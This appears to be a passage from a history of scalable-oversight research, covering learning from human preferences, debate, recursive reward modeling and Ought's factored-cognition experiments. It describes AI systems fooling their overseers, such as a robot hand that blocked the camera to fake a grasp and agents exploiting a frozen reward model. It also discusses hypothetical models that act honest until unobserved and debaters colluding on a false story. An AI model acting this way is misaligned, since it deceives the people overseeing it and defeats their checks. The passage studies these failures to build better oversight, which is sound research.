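The case for real tasks therefore rested on argument. Christiano and colleagues considered how to choose between two designs for a city's public transport. A model trained on human judgments would inherit their faults, and waiting to see how each design performed would take about ten years. Instead, a person could ask copies of $X$ to estimate the costs, identify the passengers each design would serve badly, and look for risks. The person could split each of those questions further and would still decide how to weigh the answers. $X$ would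 gradually learn those value judgments along with the facts.

They thought this should be easier than managing a team of people, because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics. The arrangement also need not be efficient, since $X$ can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about waste, but it does not address the worry raised by the relativity textbook example, that splitting the work might not help at all beyond a certain point.

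## Learning from human preferences, 2017

Amplification, like every scheme in which an overseer trains an agent, needs a way to turn people's judgments into rewards without taking too much of their time. Many machine-learning researchers doubted that one existed. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn a video game, and nobody can rate all of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that a few hours of a person's time could be enough. OpenAI and DeepMind jointly ran the study, which was the first experiment in scalable oversight. Christiano had considered using a program in place of the human, but Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that results with real people would be more persuasive.

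Other researchers had already trained agents on human comparisons, but only in much simpler settings, such as simulated machines with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, as well as agents that learned Atari games from the screen. They wanted a method for tasks that people cannot demonstrate themselves but can judge. For example, most people can tell when a one-legged robot is hopping well, even though they cannot show it how to move its joints.

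### From clips to a reward

The agent begins by acting at random. From time to time, the system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person can pick the better one, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A reward model learns from these answers to assign a reward to each moment, so that the clips people prefer have a higher total reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. As the agent's behaviour changes, the system shows people new clips, and the reward model learns from their new answers. In practice, collecting answers, training the reward model and training the agent all happen at the same time.

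People never say how good a clip is, so the reward model has to work backwards from their choices. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards it predicts for two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

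Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a 2 and the second a 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted chance that a person picks the first clip is $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. The penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person picks the first clip and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if they pick the second. In the second case, training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which moves the rewards towards equality.

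People also sometimes choose the wrong clip, even when the better one is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is a random choice between the two clips. In the example, the predicted chance becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$, and it cannot exceed 0.95 however large the gap in reward is.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Clips worth 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so the comparisons cannot fix an absolute scale, and the researchers rescaled the rewards before training the agent. The formula also assumes that everything can be ranked by giving it a single number. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this rules out circular preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers will fit. The formula is still widely used, and *RENEW* (2026) uses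 it to correct an AI system's learned model of how its environment behaves.

Comparisons are less informative than scores, but people found them easier to give consistently. People also learned much more from a short clip than from a single frame, and the clip took almost no longer to judge.

The system also selected which pairs of clips to show people. It trained three reward models on different samples of people's answers, drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This was a crude version of what Amodei and colleagues had proposed in 2016, an agent that decides which of its actions to ask about. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

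### Robots and Atari games

To test the method, the researchers used tasks with a known reward and hid it from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from the ending that falling mattered. They used the true reward to grade the results, and compared the human answers with those of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

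On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers were half as useful to equally as useful as answers from a program that used the true reward. Human answers worked better than the program's on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant. People had been instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

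The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and on BeamRider, a shooting game. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. They worked better in the racing game Enduro, where an agent acting at random seldom overtakes a car. People gave credit for getting closer to the car in front, so the agent could learn from their answers before it was able to overtake.

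In Q\*bert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) counted both Q\*bert and Breakout as games where the method failed completely. This slightly overstates the failure in Breakout, where the program's answers produced substantial improvement, though never enough to match training on the real score.

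Collecting the feedback took little time or money. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In the Atari games, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips amount to about 0.5 percent of the 50 million steps that an agent played. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Reducing the amount of human feedback much further would therefore have saved little on tasks like these.

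These results call for caution because each result from human feedback came from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. The benchmark tasks were also unusually easy to judge, because the instructions described the known reward. For the hopping robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. So the experiments showed that people could pass on a goal that someone had already defined, which is easier than judging a goal that nobody can write down.

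### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues also tried goals for which the simulator had no reward. To teach the hopping robot to do backflips, they compared 900 pairs of clips themselves in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. This took about 70 hours of simulated experience, but the simulation ran much faster than real time.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip learned from human feedback with one trained on a hand-written reward. The researchers spent two hours writing that reward, a formula that multiplied the robot's backward roll by a combination of its height and other measurements. The resulting backflip was much less elegant. That judgment is based on how the two videos look, which is probably unavoidable, since a good measure of backflips would have made the human comparisons unnecessary.

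The researchers used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background confused the agent.

### An endless rally and a false grasp

The researchers tested what would happen if people gave all their feedback at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally for as long as the game ran. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons of a beginner's play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had compared. Leike and colleagues explained that the model could predict too much reward in those situations, which led the agent to seek them out. Continued feedback can correct this kind of error, because a person comparing an endless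 rally with a winning shot will choose the shot.

Continued feedback does not help when the person giving it is mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object while people judged it from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The viewers could not judge depth from that angle, and they rewarded the false grasp.

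The Bradley–Terry formula shows why training could not correct this. Suppose viewers prefer a false grasp to an obvious miss nine times out of ten. If we ignore the allowance for slips, the reward model fits their answers by giving the false grasp about 2.2 more reward than the miss, since $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If viewers cannot tell a false grasp from a real one, they will choose each half the time, and the model will give both the same reward. Training then does not favor the real grasp, and if the false one is easier, the agent will probably learn that first.

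This is a small example of the oversight problem. As with the house-survey summaries, training rewarded whatever looked right to the judges. Adding more judges would not have helped, because they would all have watched from the same place. Asking the judges about cases where the reward models disagreed would probably not have helped either, since models trained on the same mistaken answers would tend to agree.

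OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The researchers could see that a fix was needed because they knew what a grasp was and noticed that the robot was not doing it. If a system wrote a legal argument or a large program with an equally well-hidden fault, its overseers might never learn that they needed a better way to check the work.

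OpenAI gave no figures on how often the trick appeared, so the case shows only that such failures can happen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites this case and makes a more general argument, using a mathematical model of people who compare behaviour they can only partly observe. It proves that training on their choices can lead to failures of this kind, including "deceptive inflation", in which the agent makes its performance look better than it is.

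### Why it became a base for later work

Christiano and colleagues hoped that teaching an agent through preferences would eventually be no harder than teaching it with a programmed reward. Developers could then use powerful systems to serve complicated human values as easily as simple goals. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of Amodei's views, explains why he thought this was urgent. Researchers had put most of their effort into making systems that predict and act well, because goals such as winning at Go are easy to state. If that work got too far ahead, developers might build AI as capable as people before they had much practice giving it complex goals.

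Amodei told The Register, in *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), that the results were limited to very simple environments. He thought the method could help with driving, organizing events, writing and technical support, whose goals are hard to quantify. Such tasks would need more feedback, so he suggested letting people explain themselves in words or point to the part of the screen they liked. Leike and colleagues also wanted to let people give feedback in ordinary language.

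In a July 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei called the method a small amount of progress on one safety problem, and mentioned AI systems that trick people as another remaining problem. He estimated that three or four people at OpenAI were then doing technical safety work. Some researchers had told him they could not see how this sort of machine learning was relevant to much more capable AI, and he accepted that it might not be.

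Christiano already expected plain human evaluation to fail on harder tasks. He worked on learning from human preferences partly because he could not test amplification on real tasks until someone had shown that training on expensive judgments was practical. It was also hard to interest other researchers in the flaws of a method that nobody had made to work.

He still saw the same limits in RLHF after it became a standard way to train chatbots. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said it deals with simple failures, such as a language model continuing a text as a person might have when the user wanted something else. He did not think it dealt with most of the problems that make people worry about alignment.

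The 2017 method reduced the human attention that training required, but it did not improve people's judgments. It works the same way whoever makes the comparisons, so researchers could keep the training method and look for a better overseer. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling were all ways to extend the range of tasks that people can evaluate.

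## Debate and recursive reward modeling, 2018–2019

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and researchers at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling as ways to get better judgments from the same human overseer. The two proposals largely kept the 2017 training method but changed what the overseer knows when making a choice.

### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). On hard tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to spot, so the person needs another system to point it out. That system may be wrong, so somebody has to check its objection, and then the reply to the objection. Debate continues this process until the person has heard enough to decide.

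The game has four rules:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss.

The agents improve by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. People do not have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, developers can use an agent's opening answer without a debate, since training has favoured answers that hold up against an opponent's criticism.

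Suppose someone asks two agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look like the right answer. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply to that, she loses and the answer is Bali.

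The complete case for Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate followed only one branch, leaving out the beaches, the cost and the time of year. But Alice chose the objection she thought most likely to win. If she is good at choosing, her failure on that branch is evidence that she would have failed on the others. Alice also can't change her answer, which keeps the debate short. If she had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali would still have been a good enough objection to Alaska.

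Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test. OpenAI's later trials with human debaters cast doubt on it by revealing obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments so large that neither debater can point to the step that fails.

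Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not settle on it. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither is telling any. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. The researchers also admitted that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but the agents could then collude on a consistent false story, and neither would have a reason to expose it.

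### What a limited judge can check

Irving and colleagues supported debate with an argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, $H$, that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, so it can do only a modest amount of work.

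Suppose first that $H$ sees one answer from one agent. It can then settle questions in the class NP, for which someone can supply evidence that is quick to check. One example is whether a road network allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is easy. In symbols, the answer to question $q$ is yes if

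$$\exists x.\; H(q, x) = 1$$

which means that there is some evidence $x$ that $H$ accepts.

The holiday question does not fit this pattern, because looking at Alaska does not reveal whether somewhere else is better. A second agent can help by searching for a better place. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice's answer $x$ is the best when it survives every alternative $y$ that Bob might offer:

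$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a perfectly played debate can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

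An example with prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. Bob makes her divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says four in the lower half, which is true, and three in the upper half, which is false. Bob picks the upper half and makes her divide that count the same way.

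| Range that Bob disputes | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

At each step the judge only has to check that Alice's two numbers add up to her previous one. At the end the judge checks whether 15 is prime, sees that it is $3 \times 5$, and declares Bob the winner. Narrowing 16 numbers down to one took four halvings. A dispute over the primes up to $2^{100}$, a range of about $10^{30}$ numbers, would take 100. If Alice had given the right total at the start, Bob could not have won.

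The argument assumes that the judge never makes a mistake within its limits, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. For example, Bob must know which half of Alice's count is wrong, which takes enormous effort for a range of $10^{30}$ numbers. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result does show that a judge who can check only small steps need not limit what the agents can usefully be trained to answer.

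Alice and Bob could settle a dispute about a long simulation by halving it in the same way, but only if each step has a single correct outcome. If the simulation involved coin flips, Alice could claim that the coin came up heads a hundred times in a row. Each flip would look plausible to the judge, although the whole run has a probability of $2^{-100}$. Irving and colleagues left this problem open, and later theorists have tried to relax the assumptions about the debaters.

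Human judges also differ from $H$. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge could check whether the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what those terms mean. But one debater might slip in a statement that only appears logical, and people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

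### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the researchers tested the idea on pictures. They used white handwritten digits on a black background from MNIST, a standard image collection. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only a few pixels, which gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge rather than intelligence.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from either four or six non-black pixels, chosen at random. One player had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel, and could not misreport what it showed. A search program chose the moves for both players, which were not trained. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge, to approximate perfect play.

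The researchers ran two versions of the game. In one, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge chose between that digit and the true one. In the other, the judge chose among all ten digits, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
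| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the paper *AI safety via debate* explains why the honest player had an edge. An image is likely to contain more pixels that reveal the true digit than support a false one. In one game, the liar tried to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing the curve at the bottom. The honest player revealed pixels at the top right, which most 6s do not have. The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could not reveal black pixels. Black pixels could help show that a 5 is not an 8, for example, by revealing the gap where an 8 has a stroke.

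The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% exaggerates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. The researchers partly corrected for this by playing out all nine possible lies for each image and giving the liar the win if any of them worked. When the judge chose among ten digits in both cases, debate added about 12 points with four pixels and 15 with six. Some gain was likely anyway, because a player trying to help the judge chose half of the pixels.

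The experiment supports the claim about lying for a game in which every statement is true and players can mislead only by choosing which true statements to make. It doesn't show whether agents would learn to be honest, because the researchers assigned the roles. The difference between the two versions suggests that a liar does much worse when it has to stick to one story, which is useful for designing debates. Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, go from this experiment to work from 2023 and 2024 in which people and language models debated in words.

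### Helping someone judge a novel

In November 2018, DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed extending the method of the 2017 experiments, which it called reward modeling, to results that people cannot evaluate unaided, such as machine code, a company's computer network, or the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

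In their main example, developers want to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. A person would have to read each draft in full, which takes too long for them to give much feedback. So the developers first train assistants to summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so ordinary feedback is enough to train the assistants. The person then uses the assistants' reports to judge the drafts.

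Developers can repeat this step. They first train agent $A_1$ with ordinary human feedback. $A_1$ then helps a person evaluate the work of $A_2$, $A_2$ helps evaluate the work of $A_3$, and so on. Leike and colleagues compared this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. With each new agent, the person relies more on the assistants to do the evaluation.

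The recursion assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues pointed to peer review, since writing an excellent research paper is usually much harder than assessing one, and to the widespread belief that no fast program can solve some problems in NP. They acknowledged that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking a one-word answer can take as much work as finding it. They thought it would hold if the agent also had to explain its answer, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. That seems right for a mathematical proof but is less clear for a business plan, where a fluent explanation may make a mistake harder to notice.

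The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If they report on plot, spelling, characters and prose but none of them checks for plagiarism, training won't discourage the author agent from plagiarizing. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check and another point out what the list omits.

They did not know whether mistakes would build up from one agent to the next. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let $e_k$ be the error in agent $A_k$. Suppose each round adds a new error $d$ and passes on a multiple $c$ of the previous agent's error:

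$$e_k = c\, e_{k-1} + d$$

With $d = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the errors are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never exceeding 2. With $c = 1.5$, they are 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and keep growing. Leike and colleagues hoped to limit errors by using groups of agents, or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They argued that if errors stay bounded, one can show that the whole series of agents is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction, in which each case supports the next.

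Leike and colleagues reported no test of the recursion, but they reproduced an earlier result on Atari games showing that reward modeling can fail badly even at the first level. Researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted reward rose during training while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They proposed several remedies, including collecting feedback throughout training, as in 2017.

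### How the three proposals compare

Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018) announced DeepMind's agenda on the forum LessWrong, where commenters discussed whether it was new. Wei Dai asked how it differed from a version of amplification that Christiano had already described. Leike said he was not entirely sure. Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fits his general framework of amplification and distillation, but that he understood the DeepMind group had reached it mostly independently.

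The proposals still ask different things of people:

| | What the human does | What developers train | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Splits a question into easier ones and combines the answers | A model that reproduces the combined answers directly | People can split hard problems into manageable pieces, and each round preserves alignment |
| Debate | Reads an exchange and picks the winner | An agent that plays against copies of itself | Refuting a lie before a human judge is easier than telling one |
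| Recursive reward modeling | Evaluates a result with help from assistants | A reward model and an agent for each task, including the assistants' tasks | Evaluating is easier than producing, and errors do not build up |

In the LessWrong discussion, Leike described a case in which recursive reward modeling resembles debate. One agent proposes a plan, and another suggests the plan's largest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then rates the plan. This is nearly a two-turn debate, though Leike noted that the person is more closely involved, can give a graded rating and can use non-verbal help.

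Amplification and debate are related in theory too. PSPACE can be described equivalently in terms of games of polynomial length, which matches debate, or in terms of breaking a problem down to a polynomial depth, which matches amplification. In practice, the two methods differ in who has to find the important subquestions. In the amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the expert chose them, whereas in debate the opponent looks for the weak point, so debate can work even if no person would have thought of it. Debate can also be shorter. If a judge can compare two holiday destinations, a debate can settle on the best of a thousand in two turns, because the second debater can immediately name a better one than the first debater proposed. Comparing the thousand in pairs, then the winners in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds.

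Leike and colleagues questioned whether, in debate, lying is still harder than refuting a lie when the statements are difficult to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are much more persuasive than they are. They thought that imitating an expert's step-by-step reasoning, as in amplification, might produce agents that are easier to trust than their own method would. But those agents might be less capable, because they would depend on how well the expert reasons.

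Christiano said that he and Irving expected debate and amplification either both to work or both to fail, and that this made them more confident that they were asking good research questions. Dai was less encouraged by the similarity of DeepMind's proposal. He was glad that more people would work on the approach, but disappointed that DeepMind would probably not offer one whose chances of success were independent of Christiano's. All three proposals depend on people being able to judge small pieces of a larger problem, so having three gives little protection if that assumption is wrong.

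### Good answers for the wrong reasons

All three proposals are mainly about what to reward. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, published in May 2020, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, argued that work on them had concentrated on this question, outer alignment, at the expense of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the question of whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is whether training will produce such a model.

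An assistant that summarizes the plot of a novel might report accurately because training made it honest. Another version might have some unrelated aim and report accurately only because it has worked out that this earns reward and keeps the developers from changing it. Both would write the same reports and receive the same rewards, so the rewards would not favour the honest one. The other might start to mislead people when it concludes that nobody is checking. A better judge of reports would not solve this, because the reports it sees are already accurate.

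Leike and colleagues had listed a related problem, the "reward-result gap", in which an agent behaves as if it were pursuing something other than its reward. They attributed the gap mostly to ordinary training failures, such as too little exploration or badly scaled rewards, and did not discuss a model that behaves well to get through training.

Hubinger considered versions of the proposals that added a defence: inspecting the model during training with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing. In amplification, the person and copies of the model make this check together. Hubinger warned that deception may be easier to hide than to find, even if these overseers are more capable than the model. Recursive reward modeling could use the same check. He thought oversight might be harder there if training on rewards produces deception more often than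 training by imitation, but that the method might also produce assistants that are better at inspecting other models.

In debate, each agent would inspect the other and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. To learn to do this, the agents would need examples of deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create. Hubinger also pointed out that the second debater has to defend the second-best answer, and so must argue for things it does not believe. A rule against all deception would therefore make the game unworkable. This objection is weaker under the original rules, which let both agents give the same answer.

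### Experiments on people

Nobody had yet properly tested the other unknown, the human judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that debate could amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as strengths. Debate would produce better answers if the judge gave up a prejudice once someone pointed it out, but a judge who enjoyed hearing the prejudice confirmed would reward the agent that confirmed it, and training would produce more such arguments. They guessed that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm when they are below it, but said they did not know which side people fall on.

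Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

Since AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, though the judge must be able to check a few facts. The debaters must also be good at lying. If the honest side wins only because most people lie badly, the result provides little evidence about an AI system that would lie well.

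They had already tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could expose a human liar by asking each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. The honest debater could describe the picture, while the liar would struggle to invent details that fast.

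They also held debates on theoretical computer science with judges who did not know the subject. In one, even the judge who sat through the debate believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In another, about how quickly quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Two debates on different questions cannot show that the change of format caused the different results, and Irving and Askell said the transcripts were not real data. But the liar's win shows how an honest expert can lose without making any mistake about the subject.

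Irving and Askell thought a negative result from experiments on debate between people might be worth more than a positive one. They expected alignment to become harder as AI improves, so if debate failed between people, it would probably also fail between more capable machines, whereas a success might not carry over. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's post about their paper, they announced that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Ought was already running similar experiments on amplification.

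## Ought's experiments on splitting up reasoning, 2018–2023

Amplification works only if hard thinking can be divided among workers who do not know what the others are doing, because each copy of the assistant sees one small question. In 2018, only experiments on people could test this assumption. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit led by the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, set out to test how far it was true.

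Ought used the term factored cognition for solving a hard question by splitting it into small questions that people answer separately, each with little context. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans contrast this with ordinary teamwork, where someone designing the steering for an electric car knows that the project is a car. In factored cognition, a person can solve part of a physics problem without knowing that it has anything to do with physics.

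A commenter on their post explained why amplification needs this. Developers can record many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years. If ten-minute pieces can't add up to ten years of thought, amplified assistants will be too weak to compete with systems trained in other ways.

### Question-answering trees

By July 2018, Ought had built two prototypes for breaking questions into trees of subquestions, but had tried them only informally, with one user at a time (Ought, 2018). It had also finished a project on predicting slow judgments from fast ones, a problem close to one that Amodei and colleagues had posed in 2016. People judged how likely political statements and numerical estimates were to be true several times, with more time to think on each attempt, and Ought used models to predict the slow answers, mostly from the quick ones.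 Two researchers who made the predictions by hand did about as well as simple models, which suggests that the data held few patterns to find. Ought concluded that it had spent a lot of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for little scientific gain.

Late that year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, its web app for question trees. Each had seven to ten participants, from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A participant saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass subquestions to others.

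In its December update, Ought (2018) reported that a question one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Distillation makes a twelvefold slowdown less damaging to amplification, but it still made the experiments expensive. Ought began using "oracles", people with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions so that the others could concentrate on the hard ones. It also came to prefer limits on how much participants could read and write, rather than on their time, because the 90-second limit made them frantic.

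Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but it thought the sessions had probably not reached the problem's central difficulty.

Ought's engineer Derek Elkins showed that question-answering can, in principle, carry out any computation. He used a system that stores and reuses people's answers. After he worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the system could evaluate every other expression without help. His result does not answer Yudkowsky's objection about people blindly operating some other program, because people doing that would no longer be using their own judgment at each step.

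### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought also tested a relay in which programmers took turns working on a problem. Buck Shlegeris suggested the experiment and Goldhaber ran it. A programmer spent ten minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming, then left notes and a partial program for the next player. The relay ended when someone found the right answer. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. Together, the 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

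That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, enough time for many solo attempts to succeed. Still, Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than working alone, because they had not run a proper comparison. Some players might not have been able to solve the puzzles at all. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

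In the longest game, a chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem. A mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end, because it was difficult to understand the program and find the fault in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but found that bugs often could not be separated out like this, because finding one required understanding both the problem and the program.

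### Judging a text without reading it

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to produce them again in pieces. Like Leike and colleagues, Ought thought that judging is often easier than producing. Judgments can also serve as a reward, whereas a demonstration does not show a model which of two imperfect imitations is better. Ought had also found that producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree of subquestions.

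In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A new judge with the same reading limit then had to decide which of those two answers was honest, and could ask more questions. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything. The game resembles debate, except that in debate one judge normally reads the whole exchange.

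After several months, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably. One tree was still unfinished after more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments spread over 22 people. Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the strategies suited only this game. To shorten the trees, Ought had the experts agree on one branch to contest and concede the rest, which made the game more like debate.

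Ought later ran a simpler experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), using 51 arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, then built the best case for the claim. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Ought tested three versions of every argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations, and each judge saw only one step. Ought counted a claim as accepted only if the judges thought every step was likely to be valid.

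| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The method did better than rejecting every claim, which would have scored 51%. But the figures are favourable because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the 2,722 judgments. With another setting, the method's accuracy was only 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

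The most important comparison is between depths 1 and 2, because only depth 2 splits the reasoning. Depth 2 did better by four percentage points, but with about 50 arguments, chance could easily move each figure by seven points. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown a difference between the two.

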